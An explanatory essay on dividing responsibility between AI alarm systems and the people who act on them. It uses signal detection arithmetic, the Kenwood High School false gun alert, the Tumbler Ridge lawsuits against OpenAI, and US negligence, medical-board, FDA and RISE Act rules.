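# Who is accountable when a person and an AI alarm decide together

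## How an alarm divides a decision between a machine and a person

An alarm system monitors a stream of cases for something harmful, such as a fire, a failing heart or a stolen credit card, and alerts a person when it detects a likely one. The person then decides whether to act. Hospitals, airports, factories, banks and online platforms all divide decisions this way, and many newer systems use machine learning. When harm results, it is often unclear who is responsible. A nurse may dismiss a true alarm. Police may act on a false one, as they did after the system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. The person who responded to the alarm made the last decision, but a company built the system, and an employer installed it and wrote the instructions for using it. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to divide responsibility among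 the three. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how often alarms are wrong, and why.

### From sensor to action

A hospital might monitor its patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bedside sensors record heart rate, temperature and breathing. A program, the classifier, combines the readings into a score that is high when they resemble those of past patients who had sepsis. An alarm sounds at the nurses' station only when the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A nurse, here the operator, then looks at the patient and either calls a doctor to start antibiotics or silences the alarm.

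Before the nurse hears an alarm, other people have already made several of the decisions. The company that designs and supplies the system, which EU law calls the "provider", chose the sensors, trained the classifier and probably set a default threshold. The hospital, or "deployer", decided which wards to monitor, how many patients each nurse covers and what a nurse must do when an alarm sounds, and it may also have changed the threshold. (A hospital that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.) The nurse controls only the response, within the time and information that these earlier choices leave. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly links the effectiveness of human oversight in general to design and implementation, including training and organisational practice, in its checklist on human intervention in automated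 decisions (EDPS, 2026).

### Signal, noise and the threshold

Engineers and psychologists analyse alarms with signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for describing decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, the signal is the thing to be found and noise is everything else. In the simplest version, the scores of patients without sepsis form a bell curve, and the scores of patients with sepsis form another, centred on a higher score. The curves overlap because some patients without sepsis have a fever and some patients with sepsis look well, so a score in the overlap can't establish whether a patient has sepsis.

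*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes any detector, human or machine, by two properties. Detection sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the signal and noise curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector is guessing. The response criterion, β, expresses how much evidence the detector needs before it answers "signal". It is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the threshold. A β of 1 puts the threshold where the curves cross, and a higher β puts it further right.

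Each case has one of four outcomes. A real case that sets off the alarm is a hit, and one that does not is a miss. A harmless case that sets off the alarm is a false alarm, and one that does not is a correct silence.

Suppose that the hospital's alarm catches 90% of real sepsis cases and sounds for 5% of the patients who do not have it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for recovering d′ from such figures:

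d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this alarm the difference is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9, which makes it a good detector. Its β is about 1.7.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the hospital wants to catch 99% of sepsis cases with the same sensors and classifier, it must accept false alarms for about 27% of the patients without sepsis. If it wants false alarms for only 1% of those patients, it will catch about 73% of the sepsis cases. Reducing both errors at once requires a larger d′, and so better sensors or a better classifier.

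### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Hit rates and false-alarm rates do not tell the nurse what the nurse most needs to know, which is how likely this alarm is to be true. That figure, the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real signals. With base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

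Suppose the hospital uses the same alarm in an intensive care unit, where one patient in five has sepsis, and in a general screening programme, where one in 1,000 does. The results for every 100,000 patients are as follows.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 20,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 18,000 | 90 |
| Misses | 2,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Correct silences | 76,000 | 94,905 |
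| Share of alarms that are true | 82% | 1.8% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 97.4% | 99.99% |

Both columns describe the same device, which flags 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. In the screening programme, harmless cases outnumber real ones so heavily that only about one alarm in 57 is true.

The same arithmetic applies outside hospitals. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba applied it to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Because collisions are rare, even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a more extreme case from policing and surveillance. A system tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and purchases made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern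 on 15 or more. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one attribute, which gives an average of five matches and only about a 0.02% chance of reaching 15. In a city of a million innocent people, that still produces about 226 false alarms. If ten real offenders lived there and the system caught them all, about 4% of its alarms would be true.

Raising the sepsis alarm's threshold until it sounds for only 1% of harmless cases still leaves most of its alarms in the screening programme false. Its positive predictive value rises from 1.8% to about 7%, while the misses rise from 10 to 27. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alarms may be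 false.

The right setting for an alarm depends on values as much as on engineering. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the best β equals the odds against a signal multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss. The sepsis alarm's β of 1.7 is therefore right for the intensive care unit if a missed case is a little over twice as bad as a false alarm, but right for the screening programme only if a missed case is nearly 590 times as bad. Whenever both places use the same default, somebody at the maker or the hospital has made that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

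In intensive care, a nurse told to take every alarm seriously can treat each one as real and be right about four times in five. A nurse who did that in the screening programme would start treatment for 4,995 patients who did not need it in order to reach 90 who did. There the instruction is sensible only if it means "check before acting". At five minutes an alarm, checking all 5,085 would take about 424 hours of nursing. The nurse cannot carry out the instruction unless the hospital supplies those hours and a test that separates true alarms from false ones.

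### Compliance and reliance

Researchers describe trust in an alarm as compliance when a person acts because it sounds, and as reliance when a person refrains from acting because it is silent. The distinction goes back to an experiment that Meyer reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and it matters because an operator can have plenty of one and little of the other. In the screening programme, silence is correct 99.99% of the time, so an operator has good reason to rely on it but much less reason to comply with the alarm.

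People adjust how often they respond to an alarm according to how often it is right. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant, with an alarm for faulty containers and a second task that competed for their attention. The alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed fixed, while the base rate of faulty containers varied between groups. Participants answered nearly all alarms when 90% were true, but came to answer only about 16% when 10% were true, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The participants could not check an alarm and lost points for each wrong response, so those who got mostly false alarms could score best by ignoring almost all of them, even though this would have let most of the faulty containers through.

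In a follow-up with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that revealed whether an alarm was true, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most of them and nobody ignored them all. But each check took about eight seconds, and in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, output on the competing task was about a fifth lower than in the first experiment. Whether operators can check an alarm therefore seems to matter a great deal, and those who ignore alarms are not necessarily careless. However, the button always gave the right answer, and a nurse at a bedside or a guard with a blurred video image can't count on that. A later experiment in the series also found that extra workload changed how people responded.

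Whether compliance and reliance are independent remains open. In the first of these experiments, false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, as Meyer's account predicts, but Manzey and colleagues also cite experiments in which false alarms reduced both. False alarms can also have benefits. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while a display warned them of approaching aircraft. The pilots complied less when the display produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, presumably because they did not need to check the display while it was silent.

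### The operator as a second detector

An operator who checks alarms is a second detector, with a d′ and a threshold of their own. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the operator makes the best use of an alarm by shifting that threshold, requiring less evidence than usual when the alarm has sounded and more when it has not. The gain is largest when person and machine are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the classifier has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the pair can reach only about 2.06, and will do worse than the classifier alone if the person gives it too little weight. That happened in Douer and Meyer's laboratory, where participants with a d′ of 1 worked with a classifier at 2.3 and together they reached 2.0. The calculations assume that person and machine draw on independent information. When both depend on the same poor image, the benefit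 is usually smaller.

The division also depends on whether the system waits for the person to decide. An operator is "in the loop" when nothing happens until the operator decides, as with the nurse and the antibiotics. An operator is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself and the operator monitors it and can step in. A moderator supervising a filter that deletes posts automatically is on the loop, because each deletion stands unless the moderator reverses it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the older engineering term "supervisory control" for the second arrangement. They also warn that an operator can be in the loop and contribute nothing, which happens when the alarm is the operator's only information and the operator therefore always follows it.

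### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about alarms often use the word "responsible" in different senses. The usual way of separating them derives from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, summarizes the senses as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault".

Role responsibility is what someone ought to do because of their position. Causal responsibility is how much someone's conduct contributed to what happened. Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to pay or be punished. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and philosophers often hold that it depends on control and knowledge. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Duff gives the example of a running child who knocks a guest into a valuable vase. The guest has helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame. The law can also punish people who are not to blame.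 Duff notes that under a British statute of 1964, a person carrying a banned drug was guilty even if they had reasonably mistaken it for baking powder.

In the hospital example, one nurse is covering thirty patients at night and has answered fifty false alarms since the shift began. Another alarm sounds while the nurse is trying to revive a patient whose heart has stopped. The nurse silences it, and the patient it concerned dies of sepsis. The nurse had role responsibility, because checking that alarm was part of the job. Causal responsibility is shared with whoever chose a threshold that produced fifty false alarms and whoever put only one nurse on the ward. A court might order the hospital to pay damages and require nothing of the nurse. Few people would morally blame someone who was trying to keep another patient alive, and more would blame a manager who knew about the staffing and let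 it continue.

The nurse's role was itself badly defined. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose that a duty should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties. The hospital's rule met neither condition that night. They also argue that an AI system can have tasks and can cause harm, but cannot owe damages or deserve blame, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. Any liability or blame therefore has to fall on people or institutions.

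Being called to account is milder than being at fault. Duff separates answerability, the obligation to explain what one did, from liability to blame or punishment. The nurse owes the family an explanation, and if it is a good one, no blame or punishment may follow. Someone who says that the operator "must answer" for a decision could mean either answerability or liability, and the two claims need different arguments.

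The term "causal responsibility" is itself ambiguous. For Porter and colleagues, a thing is a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test the silenced alarm, the threshold and the staffing are all causes of the patient's death, and none is more of a cause than another. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree. Their ResQu model is based on this premise and gives a score from 0 to 1 for the operator's unique share in determining what is done. The difference matters when a court divides damages by percentage, under the rule called comparative fault, because a list of causes contains no percentages.

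## Two contested alarms: a school in Maryland and a shooting in British Columbia

In October 2025, police in Maryland handcuffed a group of teenagers because of an alarm that safety staff had already cancelled. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia killed eight people, months after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had closed her account without telling the police. Victims have sued in both cases, and their complaints include some facts that the defendants accept and other claims that the defendants deny or have yet to answer.

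### Kenwood High School, October 2025

Omnilert, a company based in Virginia, sells software called Gun Detect that searches security-camera footage for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County's school district introduced it in 2023 and was running it in every school by the following spring. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports a price of $2.6 million for three years.

Two groups of people are supposed to check an image before the police hear about it. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff review images that score above a set threshold and pass some of them to the district. Staff in the district's central safety office then validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public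 Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), so principals formally have no part in deciding whether an alert is real.

The district gives this timeline for the evening of Monday 20 October:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert for the district to review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Three people review the alert and cancel it. They are the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a "Safe Schools Facilitator" from the county police department.
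- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

So the police department had its own representative among the people who cancelled the alert, 17 minutes before its officers reached the school.

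*School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' complaint, which describes what happened next. Four boys were waiting for a lift home after football practice and eating crisps that their coach had given them. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made 16-year-old Taki Allen and his three friends kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. The principal's message to parents, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, mentioned only one student whom police searched and others who witnessed it, but the complaint says that police searched all four.

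#### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints about the system and reported in November 2025. Its account of the principal's mistake, which The Banner quotes at length, partly concerns how the principal viewed the alert on a phone. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as a text message, which the investigators found that anyone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

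The principal's actions were close to what the district wanted only if the principal tried the safety office first, got no answer and then called the resource officer. The district was slow to make this rule clear. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, as The Banner reported that week. The spokesperson then corrected this and said that administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff.

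The investigators also criticised how the district had set up the system. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. District staff said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a further finding that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November.

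Explanations of the classifier's error differ slightly. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand, which held an unidentified item "at a slight angle near the hip or pocket level", rather than to the crisp bag as such. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed the error to lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Both could be true, and Matthews reports that the investigators also mentioned the object's reflective surface. Police showed Allen the image, and he said that it looked like a bag of crisps.

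Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use a person's race or gender. But software that never receives information about race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, for example if cameras capture them less clearly. Comparing its error rates across groups would show whether it does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. No test of the software could answer that, because it is a question about the operator.

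#### How often the alerts were right

According to Matthews, the investigation also found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, if the software flagged 10,000 objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

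The students' lawyers cite the same investigation for their claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false. This is a slight overstatement, because some alerts that did not need the police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the figures show that anyone who received an Omnilert alert should have expected that the police would not be needed. According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. The figures cast doubt on that number too, since 90% cannot have been the chance that police were needed unless the image was very unlike the others.

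A record like that might have led the principal to ignore the alert through the cry-wolf effect. But pupils may die if a principal ignores an alert about a real gun. A separate lawsuit accuses Omnilert of missing the handgun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. It can make sense for a principal to respond to a very unlikely threat, but sending armed officers makes much less sense when a phone call to the safety office would show whether the threat was still active.

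#### The defence and the lawsuit

Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for human review. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that school officials also said the system was working as intended, and that the superintendent defended its use. This defense has some merit, because any detector with a low threshold will produce false alarms, and the district's reviewers caught this one within two minutes. But Omnilert sells human review as well as software, and its own reviewers had already let the image through. The system was also designed to send the original alert to people who had no role in judging it, on a display where they could miss the correction.

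Four students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The case is *Allen, et al. v. Omnilert, et al.*, and the defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group that represents the students, sets out a different claim against each:

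- The police stopped and searched the students unlawfully.
- School officials failed to put procedures in place that would prevent an armed response to a false alert.
- Omnilert was negligent in providing its gun-detection services.

The complaint also adds to the official timeline, alleging that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to the county police. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) asserts that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), officials "unleashed this technology on their own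 students with no standards or protocols". The Inspector General's findings of weak procedures and poorly documented training support part of this, but the district did have a protocol, and the people it put in charge of alerts followed it.

The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee makes more specific recommendations. It wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Any of these measures might have stopped the Kenwood response even after the principal's mistake.

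### Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 to February 2026

In February 2026, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed six more people, five of them children. She also died, apparently by suicide.

The survivors' lawsuits describe an alarm that went off about eight months earlier. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, the suits make these allegations:

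- OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning".
- An internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended that the company refer them to the police.
- In June 2025 the company's leaders vetoed the referral and deactivated the account instead.
- Van Rootselaar then registered a new account.

Relatives and victims filed seven suits in April 2026, which were still in progress in September. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack filed more suits in federal court in California. They say that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities and put its reputation ahead of people's lives. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has also sued over the company's failure to notify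 the authorities about the chats.

OpenAI accepts that it did not report the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who is also a defendant, apologised for this in a public letter to the town. The apology does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the account, or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

The company disputes who made the decision and why. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the September suits blame its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any involvement in the original referral decision, and said that the company's investigators do not report to him. Kwon also rejected the charge that the people making these decisions do not put safety first. His reply confirms that there was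 a "referral decision", so somebody at OpenAI considered going to the police and the company chose not to.

At Kenwood, the maker, the deploying organisation and the police were separate bodies. In the British Columbia case, OpenAI built the classifier, ran it and employed the people who reviewed its alarms, so any mistake before the police became involved happened inside one company. Responsibility is still not simple, because if the complaints are right, the reviewers who read the conversations wanted to call the police but did not have the authority.

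#### Closing an account and calling the police

OpenAI responded to the alarm only by closing the account. A company can reasonably require more evidence before it calls the police than before it closes an account, because wrongly losing an account is an inconvenience, while someone wrongly reported to the police may face armed officers, as happened at Kenwood. A high threshold for referral also protects users who write violent fiction, or who are angry and mean nothing by it.

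OpenAI may have closed the account without a referral because it honestly judged that the evidence fell short, or because, as the plaintiffs allege, executives weighed the company's image. The company's internal records could help to decide between these explanations by showing what the reviewers wrote, what reason the decision-makers gave, and whether OpenAI had referred other accounts with similar messages.

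Base rates also matter here. The shooting revealed which account was dangerous, but in June 2025 it was one of an unknown number that the system had flagged, and most people who write about violence never commit any. This is a good defence for a company that ignores a raw alarm from its software. It is weaker if trained reviewers had read the conversations and judged that this account should be reported to the police, because they would already have separated it from the harmless ones.

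The effect of a different decision is also harder to judge in the British Columbia case. The police would almost certainly not have come to Kenwood if the principal had not called the resource officer. But if OpenAI had called the Canadian police, they would still have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act and do something whose effect lasted for eight months. The police might have succeeded, but the plaintiffs will have to argue for each step.

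### Who could have changed the outcome, and when

At Kenwood, at least seven people or groups had a chance to prevent the armed response, most of them within 20 minutes.

| When | Who | What they could have done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 October 2025 | The district | Sent alerts to fewer people and trained each principal | Inspector General's findings |
| Before 20 October 2025 | Omnilert and the district | Made a cancellation hard to miss on a phone | Inspector General's findings |
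| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | Rejected the image | Allegation that they missed a clear error |
| 7:06 p.m. | The staff who cancelled the alert | Telephoned the principal | Inference from the timeline |
| 7:06 to 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Confirmed the alert's status before calling an officer | Inspector General's findings |
| 7:17 to 7:23 p.m. | The resource officer and the precinct | Asked the safety office whether the alert was still active | Inference from the timeline |
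| From 7:23 p.m. | The responding officers | Assessed the evidence for themselves before handcuffing anyone | Allegation |

In the Tumbler Ridge case there were fewer such people, and they had months.

| When | Who | What they could have done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | OpenAI's safety team | Pressed its recommendation to tell the police | Allegation that it made one |
| June 2025 | Whoever decided against a referral | Told the police as well as closing the account | OpenAI accepts that it did not report the account, but disputes who decided |
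| After June 2025 | OpenAI | Blocked the new account, or reconsidered the referral when it appeared | Allegation that she opened one |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | The police | Investigated, if OpenAI had told them | Inference |

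## The view that the person who makes the final decision answers for it

At Kenwood, the police handcuffed four boys because a principal and then several officers chose to act on an alert. On one view, the people who made those choices must answer for what happened. A classifier only supplies information, and a person who is free to accept or reject it is responsible for what they do with it. American aviation law takes this approach to pilots. The federal rule, quoted in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and also the "final authority" over it, and the responsibility is fair because the pilot has that authority.

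### Why the last decision might matter most

Operators often have information that the classifier lacks. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, tells the story of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The protocol, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

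Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told the magazine that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. If operators contribute mainly by noticing such things, it makes sense to give them the duty to look.

Professionals also owe duties that software can't owe. In July 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. They pointed out that no software holds a medical licence, and asked that AI not practise medicine without "clear physician accountability" (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026). Wiliński and Ranisch argue in *Meaningful Responsibilisation* that doctors can, and perhaps should, take responsibility for outcomes that AI causes, even when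 they are not morally responsible in the traditional sense, because they already have obligations to their patients. In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that ultimate responsibility stays with them when they use AI. That is a small sample, and surgeons have far more authority than most people who answer alarms.

The remaining argument is that responsibility keeps people attentive. Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, suggest that maintaining standards may require people to be responsible and to feel responsible. A nurse who expects the manufacturer to take the blame has less reason to get up and look at the patient. This is a prediction about behaviour, so unlike the other arguments it could turn out to be false.

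### What negligence law asks

This view is most developed in medicine, because courts have long had to decide when a professional's mistake deserves compensation. A patient suing for negligence must show that the professional owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The professional breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done with the resources available.

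A machine's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it. In simplified form, the outcomes of the four combinations are as follows.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | No injury, so no claim | Injury, and negligence if a competent colleague would have followed it |
| Advice is wrong | Injury, and negligence if a competent colleague would have rejected it | No injury, so no claim |

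An operator is therefore not liable merely for being wrong. The court compares the operator with other competent professionals, not with the machine, which favours those who follow ordinary practice. Suppose a program recommends twice the usual dose of an antibiotic. A doctor who gives the double dose and injures the patient will probably lose in court, because colleagues would have given the usual dose. A doctor who gives the usual dose will probably win, even if the patient needed the double dose and suffered without it.

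Doctors thus have a legal incentive to follow AI only when it agrees with what they would have done anyway. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now the safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool". Doctors who use it that way lose much of the benefit of any system that is better than ordinary practice. But the standard of care can change, and once most competent doctors follow a program's advice, a doctor who ignores it may need a good reason. Gerke notes that potential jurors in one study already saw following correct AI advice as reasonable.

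Unlike treatment advice, an alarm is mainly a prompt to check the patient. A nurse who silences one without checking will often fall below the standard of care, but that standard also takes account of the resources available. The nurse who silenced a sepsis alarm while trying to revive another patient could argue that any competent nurse, alone on that ward, would have done the same. Negligence law therefore requires the person who made the final decision to explain it, but does not always make that person liable for damages.

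### What medical boards ask

The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024) uses stronger language. Under its April 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for "any harms that occur". Read literally, that would include harms no competent doctor could have prevented. But the rest of the policy refers repeatedly to the standard of care, so boards that adopt it would probably not discipline a doctor who acted reasonably.

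The policy sets out what doctors should do when they use AI:

- A doctor who follows its recommendation should be able to give a reason, and may fall below the standard of care without one, even if the patient does well.
- A doctor who departs from its recommendation should write down why, and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.
- A doctor who uses a "black box", a system too complex for people to follow, should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

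Doctors must justify their decisions whether or not they agree with the AI, but the policy explicitly requires a written reason and a defence only when they disagree. A busy doctor might reasonably conclude that agreeing is less trouble. The policy also requires doctors to document how they used each result, which is sensible for a few recommendations a day but time-consuming for alarms. If doctors handled the 5,085 alarms in the sepsis screening programme, one minute of notes on each would add about 85 hours to the 424 hours of checking.

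The federation asks hospitals to train doctors, show them how well each tool performs and review the tools regularly. But state boards can't directly enforce this, because they can discipline only the people they license. AI that works without a doctor is a newer problem for the boards, because a rule that holds the final decision-maker responsible applies to no one if no doctor makes a final decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has formed a workgroup to draft recommendations, with particular attention to tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision.

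### The FDA's test: can the professional check the advice?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous readings from a sensor.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
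3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion builds the final-decision view into device regulation. If professionals can check the software's advice, the law relies on them to catch mistakes and does not regulate the software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, what data it needs, and whether any of a patient's data are missing. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the published guidelines can meet this criterion.

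The FDA classes software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software provides a specific diagnosis and supports a decision that somebody must make quickly. The agency reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. Similarly, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape regulation, but the same software becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

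The boards' federation expects a doctor to offer an interpretation of how the AI reached its output, but the FDA assumes there will rarely be time to examine an urgent alarm. This conflict is awkward for anyone who wants the nurse or doctor to bear ultimate responsibility for an alarm. Both positions can be lawful, because the FDA is deciding whether to regulate the software, not who should compensate an injured patient. But the FDA's reasoning could help a lawyer defend a nurse.

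The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a minor correction to the version issued on 6 January. The agency's website still listed the January guidance as final in September. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency issued the 6 January revision without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner described the aim as cutting unnecessary regulation. The revision changed little for alarms. According to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth and still did not define "time-critical". The guidance is non-binding, so a maker may argue for a different reading of the statute.

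### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in June 2025 that would apply the final-decision view to developers' liability. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, would bar people from suing a developer over an AI product's errors if a "learned professional" was using the product to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise "independent professional judgment" when they use tools.

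To earn this immunity, the developer would have to publish two documents before deployment. The "model card" describes the product's training data, performance and limitations, and the "model specification" contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. If it failed to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure, it would lose its immunity for any harm that resulted from the delay.

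In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis presents the bill as confirming professionals' existing duty to verify an AI system's output and stand behind their own advice. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Lummis said that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". It is reasonable to offer makers protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, because professionals can't check a tool if its maker hides its weaknesses, and makers may disclose more if doing so protects them.

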